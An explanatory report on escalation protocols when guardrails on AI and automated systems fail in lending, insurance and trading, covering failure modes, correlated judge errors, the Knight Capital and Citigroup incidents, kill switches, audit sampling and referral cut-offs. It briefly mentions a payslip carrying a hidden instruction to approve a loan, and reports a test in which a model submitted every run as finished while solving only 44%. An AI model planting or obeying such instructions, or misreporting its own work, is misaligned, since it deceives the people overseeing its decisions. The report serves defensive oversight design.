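# Escalation protocols for when AI guardrails fail in regulated decisions

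## What a guardrail is and how it can fail

Banks, insurers and benefit agencies use automated systems to approve loans, refuse claims, pay benefits and block suspicious payments. A growing number of these systems contain AI, usually a statistical model that scores cases or a language model that reads documents and drafts letters. Guardrails are checks that the organisation places outside the decision-making model to limit what it may output or do. Escalation means passing a case, or control of the whole system, to someone with the authority to decide what to do. An escalation protocol is the plan for what happens when a guardrail stops a case or fails. It sets out who must be told, who may stop the system, which cases go to a person, and what happens to the people waiting for an answer.

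### One loan application

Suppose a customer asks a bank for a $20,000 loan and uploads her payslips. The decision pipeline is the series of steps from her request to a decision that takes effect. Data checks confirm that the form is complete and that the credit file belongs to her. A language model extracts a monthly income of $4,000 from the payslips. A scoring model estimates a 3% chance of default and proposes approval. Guardrails then check the proposal against set limits. For instance, her total debt repayments may not exceed 40% of her income, and the system may not lend more than $25,000 on its own. If every check passes, the pipeline records an approval and the language model drafts a notice to the customer, which is checked separately before the bank sends it.

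The 40% cap is a fixed rule. Fixed rules are cheap to run, give the same result every time, and can be read by an auditor, but they work only on the fields and situations their writers thought of. *AgentTrust* (2026), a paper on vetting the actions of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating other software), found that on unfamiliar cases hand-written rules reached 48% accuracy, while a general language model acting as judge reached about 84–85%. The gap is probably smaller for a bank's credit limits, since a debt cap is much easier to define than a dangerous command.

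Classifiers are models that sort text into categories. An input classifier checks what goes into the main model, such as a payslip with a hidden instruction to approve the loan, and an output classifier checks what comes out. Microsoft's content filter for its Azure AI service does both. Its core categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, so a polite letter that gives an applicant a false reason for her refusal fits none of them. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, argue that discrimination and plausible but wrong financial advice routinely pass such filters. They work for an AI governance vendor and have a commercial interest in saying so, but test results are consistent with their claim. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025) ran existing guardrails on data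 from four exercises in which testers tried to provoke bad output from financial applications, and reported a safety gap. Classifiers can also become less reliable when the systems they check change. The fine-tuned classifier in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) did well on the agents in its training data and worse on new ones. A bank might face this problem with every new loan product.

A second model can judge the first model's decision. It is given the whole file and asked, for example, whether the evidence supports the approval. This lets it catch problems that no one thought to write a rule for, such as a mismatch between payslip and employer, but it can also repeat the first model's mistake.

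Permission and spending limits restrict actions regardless of the surrounding text. By contrast, a different paper with the same name, *AgentTrust* (2026), observes that a text classifier's verdict on a command to erase a disk depends on the words around it, and not on the fact that the command can't be undone. The $25,000 ceiling holds even if every model in the pipeline is wrong. But it doesn't stop a bad loan of $20,000, or even four thousand such loans unless the bank also caps the daily total.

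### Trips, misses and outages

Suppose an applicant has a mortgage, and the new loan would bring her repayments to 46% of her income. That exceeds the 40% limit, so the guardrail holds the application. This is called a trip, and it means the guardrail has worked. A loan officer has to review that one case while the system continues processing others. The bank should still count its trips, because a jump from 2% of applications to 20% overnight would suggest a fault earlier in the pipeline.

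Suppose the language model misreads the annual figure on the payslip, $48,000, as her monthly pay. Her repayments then appear to be just under 4% of her income, so the rule passes the loan. This is a miss, meaning the guardrail ran but let through something it should have stopped. Correcting her loan is only a small part of the response, because the same misreading has probably affected other applicants. The bank also needs a lookback, which is a review of past decisions to find the ones the failure affected, and it has to restrict automatic approvals until it knows how widespread the problem is.

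In an outage, the guardrail does not run because it has crashed, timed out or been bypassed. If the service that adds up existing debts goes down at 2 p.m., applications after that time have no ratio to compare with the cap. The bank must immediately decide what to do with the waiting applications. It can later rerun the check on every application from the outage. This is much easier than a lookback after a miss, because nobody knows when a miss began.

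Misses are the hardest to notice because they leave the same record as a correct approval, while a trip leaves a held case and an outage normally leaves an error. Reviewers tend to learn of a miss late and from outside the pipeline, through a default, a complaint or an audit sample. Wrongful refusals are even harder to notice because an applicant who is denied a loan has no chance to show that she would have repaid it.

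A badly handled outage can also be hard to notice. According to Microsoft's documentation as of November 2025, if the content filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering and returns the ordinary success code. The only sign is an error message inside the field for filter results. A bank whose software checks only the success code will not know about the outage.

### When the guardrail repeats the model's mistake

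A second check adds less safety when it tends to fail on the same cases as the first. Suppose the scoring model is wrong on 4% of applications and a judge model on 10%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.4% of applications, or 4 in 1,000. But if the judge is wrong on 50% of the cases the scoring model got wrong, both are wrong on 0.04 × 0.50 = 2%, or 20 in 1,000. Five times as many bad decisions then get through, even though each model's overall accuracy is unchanged.

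In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how similar different models' mistakes are. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. For two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, the figure was 97%. That pair is about the closest case in the data to a guardrail built on the same model as the system it checks. Shared mistakes matter when one model judges another, because a judge that makes a different mistake still disagrees and so still raises a flag. In a yes-or-no decision, two models that are both wrong always agree, so no flag is raised. When the researchers used models to grade other models, each judge overrated the models weaker than itself,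 because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer.

Buying the judge from another company seems to reduce shared errors only a little. Kim and colleagues found that a shared developer raised agreement on errors by about seven percentage points on one leaderboard and two on the other, and that more accurate models made more similar errors regardless of developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Using a different type of judge may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a commercial "decision model", though the paper could not separate the possible causes, which may include disagreement among the human graders. Most of this evidence comes from exam questions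 and grading tasks. The test closest to a regulated decision is one by Kim and colleagues, in which 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of résumés and job descriptions, and their errors were also correlated.

A check that draws on different evidence would help more. A judge that rereads the same payslip may well misread it again, while a tax record or a call to the employer would expose the error. The problem also affects checks that don't use a model. The 40% rule in the example is plain arithmetic, but it failed along with the language model because it took its income figure from that model.

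### Escalating a case and escalating the system

A human in the loop approves each of an automated system's actions before it takes effect, while a human on the loop monitors the system and can step in. A bank might put loan officers in the loop for loans above $25,000 and on the loop for the rest.

The application at 46% of income needs escalation as a single case. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes how an AI agent's guardrails can do this. They check each action before it runs and return corrective feedback. After the last failed retry, they block the action permanently and alert a person, attaching the full history so that the reviewer doesn't have to start from nothing. *Safety Sentry* (2026) points out that most guards return only a yes or a no. It proposes three verdicts, execute, ask or refuse, so that a guard can refer an action to a person without refusing it. Deciding when a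 guard should ask is a separate design problem.

The misread payslip is a different problem, because loan officers could decide every case in front of them correctly and the pipeline would still approve the others. Someone has to take control of the system. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs, systemic oversight recalibrates or redesigns the system, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. In their hospital example, a radiologist overrides one wrong reading of a scan, while the clinical lead suspends the AI tool for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor. The weak point is the handover between these two roles. When Gaube and colleagues wrote down the oversight roles for a hiring system, they found two formally appointed overseers and a risk that neither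 would take responsibility. A loan officer who has overridden the same error five times in a morning needs to know whom to call, and that person needs the authority to switch the system off.

A full response to a failure runs through seven stages:

1. Detect the failure, and establish whether it is a trip, a miss or an outage.
2. Contain it. The bluntest tool is a kill switch, a control that halts a system's actions at once; switching off automatic approvals while people go on using the scores is milder.
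3. Route the affected cases to a person with the authority and the information to decide them.
4. Hold or decide each case. A held case needs an undecided state, meaning a recorded status with an owner, a reason and a deadline (which the law often sets).
5. Investigate the cause, and use a lookback to find everyone it affected.
6. Repair the guardrail, and also the wrong decisions.
7. Report to regulators, to the people affected and, where a vendor supplied the system, to the vendor.

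Not every case goes through all the stages in order. A tripped guardrail may need only the third and fourth stages, and a required report can be due long before the investigation ends.

### Failing open and failing closed

When a guardrail is unavailable, the pipeline either fails closed and stops acting, or fails open and carries on without the check. Microsoft's filter fails open. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that keeps programmers from sending confidential data to AI coding tools, fails closed. It blocks the request after a timeout (ten seconds by default), a network error or an unreadable answer. The paper justifies this on the grounds that a leak is irreversible, while a false alarm merely inconveniences a developer.

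The comparison is sound, but in regulated decisions the second harm is rarely just an inconvenience. In August 2025 PayPal's fraud filter broke down and the company sent banks unchecked direct debits alongside legitimate ones, according to a *Süddeutsche Zeitung* report cited in the BBC's *European banks hit by rogue PayPal payments worth 'billions'*. PayPal mentioned only a temporary service interruption. If the newspaper is right, the filter failed open and the banks had to block the payments. The newspaper put the blocked payments above €10 billion, while a banking source quoted in Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns* put them somewhere between hundreds of millions and billions. The freeze protected account holders but, according to TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions*,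 it also delayed payments for online merchants and customers.

In medicine, a stop can do physical harm. Many US health plans require prior authorization, the insurer's approval before a treatment, as a check on unnecessary care. On 21 February 2024, a cyberattack disabled Change Healthcare, which carries those requests from doctors to insurers. Approval was still required, but the means of requesting it was gone, so the arrangement failed closed. Nearly 1,000 hospitals answered the American Hospital Association's *AHA Survey* (2024), and almost 40% of them reported that patients had difficulty getting care because of delays in approvals and similar insurer requirements. Hospitals have their own objections to prior authorization, so the figure deserves some caution, but HealthLeaders described one health system performing fewer elective operations as a result of the disruption.

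The solution was to relax prior authorization selectively. On 6 March, CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, encouraged private Medicare insurers to remove or relax the requirement, provided that they treated similar patients alike (*Addressing Impacts Related to the Cyberattack on Change Healthcare*, 2024). A day later UnitedHealth Group (2024), which owns Change Healthcare, suspended prior authorization in its Medicare Advantage plans for most outpatient services until the end of March. It kept the requirement for durable medical equipment, cosmetic procedures and certain drugs. Elevance and Humana, two other large insurers, did not answer questions about whether they would do the same, according to Claims Journal (2024).

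UnitedHealth took fifteen days to settle on its list of exceptions, but nothing in the list depended on the details of the attack, so an insurer could have written it years earlier. A bank can likewise decide in advance that new loans will wait when the affordability check is down and that small card payments will go through. It can base these choices on which error it could still undo the next day.

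Several of the cases below involve conventional automation, including Knight Capital's trading software and Michigan's benefit-fraud system. This report includes them because their public records are complete enough to trace a failure from the first warning to the final outcome, which is still rare for AI. Much of the response is the same for AI, since a bank has to stop a malfunctioning system and find the people it harmed whatever software it uses. Detection and investigation differ more. A conventional program generally repeats its error under the same conditions, so an investigator can rerun it and reproduce the failure, whereas a language model may misread one payslip and then correctly read another that is nearly identical.

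## Detecting and stopping a failure at Knight Capital and Citigroup

The first two stages of a response are noticing the failure and containing it. Share trading is useful for studying both because a faulty order can move billions of dollars within minutes, and regulators can later reconstruct events almost minute by minute. Software malfunctioned at Knight Capital, a US broker, in 2012, and a trader at Citigroup in London mistyped an order in 2022. In both cases, the firm's computers produced early evidence of the problem, but nobody who saw it stopped the trading in time.

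### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, a program called SMARS, split each incoming "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges and other trading venues. The fullest account of the failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

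The trouble started with Power Peg, a router function that Knight used until 2003. It counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent was complete. Knight left the unused function on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counting step to another part of the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would have sent orders endlessly if anyone had switched it on.

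In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, due to begin on 1 August. Its new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation, and nobody noticed that the eighth server still had Power Peg and lacked the new code.

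The first evidence appeared at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when some orders for pre-market trading reached the router and an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the failure.

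When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Over about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders passed through the old code and produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

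Senior staff saw almost immediately that large positions were building up in an account that held trades Knight's systems could not match to a parent order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell which system was responsible.

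The technology team looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Rolling back to an earlier version is a common repair, but here it made the problem worse. Incoming orders still activated the reused flag, which triggered Power Peg in the old code, so those seven servers began making the same error as the eighth.

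A firm can avoid this by testing a rollback in advance against the orders it now receives, since conditions may have changed since the old version last worked. Knight could also have disconnected the router and then looked for the cause. The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures to guide staff in an incident, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight eventually lost over $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of the failure.

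### The duties Knight breached

The SEC penalised Knight $12 million under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which it had adopted in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. In its announcement, the SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule. It found breaches of these duties:

- Brokers must have controls that prevent erroneous orders. Knight had no adequate check at the point where orders left the router.
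- Brokers must prevent orders that exceed preset capital limits. Knight had no firm-wide limit that automatically blocked further orders.
- Brokers must document and maintain a system of risk controls and procedures. Knight's written description was incomplete, and its procedures for installing code and handling incidents were inadequate.
- Brokers must regularly review whether the controls work. Knight's reviews had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.
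- The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. Knight's certificate said only that the firm had "processes" to comply, which the SEC put down to an unintentional drafting error.

The SEC also found that Knight had broken separate short-selling rules, because many of the unintended orders sold shares that Knight neither owned nor had arranged to borrow.

The most instructive of these failures is that Knight did not check orders as they left the router. Its guardrails against erroneous orders examined them before they reached the router, and the 212 parent orders passed because they were valid at that point. The SEC suggested a control that compares the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. This would have worked even if nobody knew Power Peg existed, because a properly working router does not turn 212 orders into millions. A lender has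 the same problem if it checks a loan when the scoring model approves it but not when the payment system sends the money.

Knight had also had an earlier warning. In October 2011 it ran a weekend recovery exercise with test data, and on Monday morning one trading desk mistakenly kept using that data to generate live price quotes. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing only the problem that had occurred.

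### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order form accepted a size in dollars or in units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the form created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. Two regulators each published a *Final Notice* with their findings in 2024: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how UK financial firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that oversees their soundness.

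The trader checked the value of the basket before sending it, but the field the trader looked at relied on an outside price feed that was unavailable. The software substituted a price of −1 and multiplied it by the number of units, so the screen showed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, that was the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total. The outage made the check fail open, and the substituted price made the failure especially misleading, because an empty field would have shown that the price was missing.

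At 8:56 a pop-up window appeared with 711 warning messages, 18 of them visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 came from hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The other 646 came from soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss all at once without reading them, and did. One soft block was meant to warn about the basket's total size, but its message, at the bottom of the list, read only that the total could not be found because market data was missing. A final box then showed the roughly $196 billion that remained after the hard blocks, and the trader clicked "OK".

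The FCA's figures show what happened to the orders:

| Outcome | Orders | Value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by the trading system during execution | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still available to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

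Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares across 13 European countries before the cancellation at 9:10. The amount was that small partly because the trading algorithm was spreading the sales over the rest of the day. Even so, an index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

The hard blocks worked as designed, but they applied to each order separately. They stopped any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, and 291 orders were small enough to get through. Since 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had also used a hard block on the total value of a basket, set at $4 billion by 2022. The firm had never introduced that block in London, and the FCA found that it would have cancelled the entire basket. A bank that caps the size of each loan but not the total it lends each day has the same weakness.

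Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million after each regulator applied a 30% discount for early settlement. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, described the case as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The PRA considered the failings more serious because it had repeatedly warned the firm since 2018 about its trading controls.

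### What an alert needs

An alert needs an owner who is watching for it, a threshold that separates real problems from noise, and an action the owner is authorised to take. Knight's 97 emails had none of these. Citigroup had two monitoring teams and many alerts, yet it was the trader who found the error.

The team that normally watched orders from Citigroup's own desks was on scheduled leave that morning. At 8:48 it handed its duties to a desk that mainly served outside clients and did not ordinarily monitor suspended orders from internal desks. Eight minutes later, that desk's monitoring tool received 284 alerts, each for an order above $25 million, but the desk did not escalate them. As the market fell, its staff called other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why. The desk was formally responsible for the alerts, but it was busy with other work and did not connect the market's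 fall with Citigroup's own orders.

A separate team monitored for disorderly markets. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, so the team saw only eight. It emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied. Email was a poor choice because it did not stop anything and the sender could not tell whether anyone had read it.

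Thresholds also become less useful if nobody maintains them. One Citigroup control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. Staff raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it until after the incident two years later. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA found that the old setting would have suspended more orders and reduced the sales. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, calls for temporary threshold changes to revert to their earlier values. Giving every temporary threshold an expiry date is the simplest way to do this.

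Good alerts also show the largest problem first. In May 2018, Citigroup staff overlooked one rejected order because their monitoring tool did not rank alerts by size or link related orders, and the firm lost $2.7 million. For the 2022 basket, one message with the total value would have been far more useful than 284 separate ones.

A lender could write an alert as a complete instruction, so that staff can act before they understand the fault. For example, if guardrails hold more than 10% of loan applications in any hour, the duty manager switches off automatic approvals and calls the head of lending. A named deputy takes over if the manager does not acknowledge the alert within five minutes.

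A warning lets the person at the screen proceed, so it suits an unusual action that may well be legitimate, such as a large sale for a large client. A hard block is for actions that no one at that level should take alone. Its limit has to be high enough to allow legitimate business, but not so high that it stops almost nothing. After the incident, Citigroup lowered its limit for single orders from $2 billion to $250 million and added a $4 billion limit for baskets in London.

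### Kill switches in US and EU trading rules

The trader noticed the problem at 9:07, when a risk screen showed a large and growing short position in European shares. Finding the error and cancelling the orders, which required several attempts, took until 9:10:30. A kill switch is meant to shorten the time between noticing a problem and stopping it.

Rule 15c3-5 requires controls that automatically refuse orders beyond preset limits, which are meant to reduce the need for a kill switch. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) explains that these controls must be under the broker's own "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. The requirements of the rule that the SEC listed in the Knight case do not include a kill switch by name, but the SEC treated Knight's lack of guidance on disconnecting a system as part of the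 breach. A US broker therefore needs both a way to disconnect a system and written instructions for when to do it.

EU law is more explicit. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm, and the trader, desk or client, behind each order, since otherwise it could only stop everything. Compliance staff must either have direct access to the kill switch or be able to contact someone who does at all times. At least once a year, the firm must test whether its systems and controls, including the kill switch, can cope with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. Knight's monitoring screen, which gave inaccurate reports under heavy trading, might have failed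 such a test.

Cancelling unexecuted orders would have helped Citigroup, which still had $24.6 billion of orders available to trade, but Knight's router would have sent new ones. The same regulation therefore also requires firms to be able to switch off the algorithm itself where necessary.

*Kill functionality* (2017), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, clarifies that a firm may combine several switches and procedures rather than build a single button for all its systems. One decision must still be enough to immediately withdraw all the firm's orders, or any chosen part of them. Trading venues provide a backup. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires a venue to be able to cancel a member's orders if the member asks and is technically unable to do so itself, or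 if the order book contains erroneous duplicates.

The most recent development is ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, published in February 2026 after a review prompted by the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. The briefing is not binding and does not change the law, but a summary by the law firm CMS, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect. ESMA recommends that firms consider retesting an algorithm after any change to its thresholds, alert triggers or kill-switch logic, or after retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Firms that use an outside supplier's algorithm should be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent or help.

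That last recommendation is particularly relevant to banks and insurers that rent AI models. If only the vendor can turn the model off, the bank has to wait for the vendor to respond. A bank can keep control by placing its own switch between the model's output and the step that approves a loan. The switch will not undo decisions already made, just as cancelling orders did not reverse Citigroup's sale of $1.4 billion of shares.

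### Finding a miss that leaves no trace

Knight's and Citigroup's errors became obvious within minutes because positions grew and prices moved. A miss like the misread payslip produces no such signal, so the lender has to look for it.

A lender can check for failures by feeding the pipeline test cases with known answers. For example, it can create a fictional applicant with a payslip showing $48,000 a year and enough debt to exceed the 40% repayment limit, then check whether the guardrail holds the application. The test case should run through the entire pipeline. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time, which could not reveal gaps between them. In the payslip example, the language model and the debt rule might each pass a separate test even if the pipeline as a whole fails. Knight lost $7.5 million because of leftover test data, so the lender must also keep test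 cases from turning into real loans.

The lender also needs a regular signal that the guardrail is running. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes between whether a check ran properly on the intended item and whether its judgement was sound. The lender can test the first by comparing counts. If the pipeline made 2,000 decisions today but the guardrail recorded only 1,940 verdicts, 60 decisions went through unchecked. This comparison would expose even a silent outage like that of Microsoft's content filter. Each verdict should identify the application and the version of the guardrail, because a verdict on an earlier draft of an application is little evidence about the final one.

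Jarmak also notes that a review can record a rejection without preventing the action. Citigroup's 284 alerts for large orders had this defect, since the orders continued to trade whether or not anyone looked at the alerts. The lender tests for it by submitting a case that the guardrail must reject and confirming that the payment system did not pay out.

Known-answer tests find only the errors that somebody thought to test for. To find others, the lender has to audit a random sample of the decisions that the guardrail passed, with a person going back to the original documents. Suppose that a fraction *p* of these decisions contain an undetected error. The chance that one randomly chosen decision is correct is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore:

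1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 0.5% of decisions are wrong and the lender audits 600, its chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.995^600, or about 95%. At 50 audits a day, the chance is about 39% after two days and reaches 95% after 12. If the system makes 2,000 decisions a day, it will have made about 120 wrong ones in those 12 days.

Rarer errors take much longer to find. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong decision, the lender needs roughly 3 divided by *p* audits, where *p* is the share of decisions that are wrong. If one decision in a thousand is wrong, that means about 3,000 audits, or 60 working days. An error that affects 5% of decisions would take 59 audits, a little over a day's work.

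The formula assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they catch only 80%, the chance of finding at least one error in 600 audits falls from 95% to about 91%, and the lender needs about 750 audits to get back to 95%. An auditor who sees only the income figure that the model extracted would catch none of the misread payslips, however many files the lender checked.

If 600 audits find no errors, the error rate is probably below 0.5%, but it could still be 0.3%, which would mean six wrong decisions a day in this example. The audits could also miss a fault that began yesterday, because most of the sample would predate it. Lenders can reduce this risk by auditing more heavily after a change to the model, the guardrail or the application form. Once an audit finds an error, the lender still has to estimate how many past decisions the fault affected.

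The same arithmetic applies to test cases for a language model, which may make an error only some of the time. If the model misreads 10% of annual payslips, a single test case has a 90% chance of missing the problem, while 30 varied cases have about a 96% chance of exposing it.

### Measuring a guardrail's miss rate

A guardrail's miss rate, the share of bad cases it lets through, can be far higher than the error rate among the decisions it passes. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 loan applications break the lender's rules, and the guardrail stops 150 of them. It misses the other 50, so its miss rate is 25%. Yet only about 0.5% of the applications it passed are bad, because nearly all the rest were good already. Overall accuracy is even more misleading, because a guardrail that never stopped anything would be correct on 98% of these applications.

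The lender needs enough known bad cases to measure the miss rate. Jarmak gives the example of a workload in which 2% of items are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A test set with 40 defective, 40 borderline and 40 routine items gives a much steadier estimate. The lender then needs to reweight the results to describe the live system, because bad cases are far more common in the test than in practice.

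Jarmak reports a software engineering test that shows how many failures an AI system can miss when it judges its own work. Four models completed 1,750 runs on 50 programming tasks, and an independent check established whether each run had solved its task. One model submitted work in every run but had solved the task in only 44% of them. If its decision to submit is treated as a quality check, its miss rate was 100%. This figure cannot be applied to a bank, because a separate guardrail should do better and programming tasks differ from loan decisions. However, a bank that knows the correct outcome of past applications can use the same test design by running its guardrail on them and counting the bad ones it passes.

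## When a system should leave a case undecided

Audits find wrong decisions after they have taken effect. A lender can prevent some of them by letting the system pass doubtful cases to a person. Researchers call this a reject option. A classifier that predicts whether an applicant will repay can answer yes, answer no, or reject the question and leave the applicant's case undecided. Someone then has to review the case while the applicant waits, so the lender has to work out when a referral is worth the extra time and work.

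### Chow's rule

The standard answer to when a system should leave a case undecided comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest overall risk. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rejection rule and showed how the error rate falls as the system rejects more cases.

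In the simplest version, an error costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and a referral costs *d*. Suppose the model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the highest of these is *m*. If the system gives that answer, it will be wrong with probability 1 − *m*, so its expected cost is also 1 − *m*. A referral costs *d* whatever the true answer is. Referral is therefore cheaper when *d* < 1 − *m*, which is the same as:

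*m* < 1 − *d*

If referring a case is a fifth as bad as making an error (*d* = 0.2), the system should decide only when it gives one answer a probability of at least 80%. With two possible answers, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 50%, so once *d* reaches 0.5, referring the case is never better than choosing that answer.

This version assumes that both kinds of error do equal harm and that the person who receives the case always gets it right, but neither assumption is true of loans.

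### Two cut-offs for a loan

Suppose that approving a bad loan costs $8,000, refusing a good applicant costs $2,000 and a review costs $200. If *p* is the applicant's chance of default, the expected costs are:

- approve: 8,000*p*
- refuse: 2,000(1 − *p*)
- refer to a reviewer who is always right: 200

Approval has an expected cost of $8,000*p*, where *p* is the chance of default, so it is cheaper than a $200 review when *p* is below 2.5%. Refusal has an expected cost of $2,000(1 − *p*), so it is cheaper than review when *p* is above 90%. The system should refer everyone in between. If it could not refer anyone, it would need a single cut-off at 20%, where the two expected costs are equal. An applicant at that cut-off has an expected cost of $1,600 under either automatic decision, eight times the cost of a review.

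The customer who asked for $20,000 had an estimated 3% chance of default. A single cut-off at 20% would easily approve her. But automatic approval has an expected cost of $240, so a bank with these costs should have someone look at her file first.

The cut-offs depend on whose losses the organisation counts. The $2,000 might cover only the bank's lost profit, and the applicant may lose far more from a wrongful refusal. If a benefit agency valued the harm of a wrongful refusal at $20,000, its system could refuse claims automatically only when it was more than 99% sure. An organisation that cannot agree on a dollar value for this harm can follow *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) and have its system decide as many cases as possible while keeping the error rate among those cases below a fixed limit.

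Reviewers also make mistakes, as they do when they check automated health-insurance denials. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, add the expected cost of those mistakes to the cost of review. If reviewers are wrong about a fraction *e* of good and bad applicants alike, a review of the loan costs:

200 + *e*[8,000*p* + 2,000(1 − *p*)]

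Comparing this with the cost of each automatic decision gives new cut-offs:

| Reviewer error rate | Approve below | Refuse above |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 2.5% | 90% |
| 10% | 5.4% | 61.5% |
| 20% | 8.8% | 43.8% |
| 40% | 17.9% | 22.7% |

The band of undecided cases disappears once reviewers are wrong about 44% of the time. A bank therefore has to measure its reviewers' error rate before it sets the cut-offs. It should measure again when referrals increase because, as Singh and colleagues warn, a heavy workload tires reviewers and leads them to make more errors.

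### How many reviewers the band needs

Chow's rule applies to each case separately, as if a reviewer were always free. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 applications a day and 12% of them, or 1,200, fall in the referral band. If one person can complete 35 reviews a day, the bank needs 35 reviewers.

Singh and colleagues state that such a queue stays under control only if cases arrive more slowly than the reviewers as a group can finish them. In the example, the bank's reviewers can finish only 25 more cases a day than they receive. If a change in the economy pushed the referral rate from 12% to 13%, the backlog would grow by 75 cases a day until someone intervened.

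An outage is much worse. If the affordability check fails and the bank sends every application to a person, it needs 286 reviewers. With 35, the backlog grows by 8,775 cases a day. After a one-day outage, the bank can run the restored check on the waiting applications, and if the usual 12% need a person, 1,053 remain. A bank staffed only for its normal workload has just 25 reviews a day to spare, so clearing those cases would take 42 working days. Five extra reviewers would cut that to about six.

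When reviewers are scarce, the bank should give them the cases where they add the most. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the best policy subtracts a "shadow price" from the expected benefit of using each person or model. The shadow price reflects how scarce their time is. In the loan example, a shadow price of $400 would raise the effective cost of a review from $200 to $600. With perfect reviewers, the system would then approve applicants whose chance of default is below 7.5% and refuse those above 70%. An applicant with a 5% chance of default would no longer get a review, although it would be worth more than its $200 cost if a reviewer were free.

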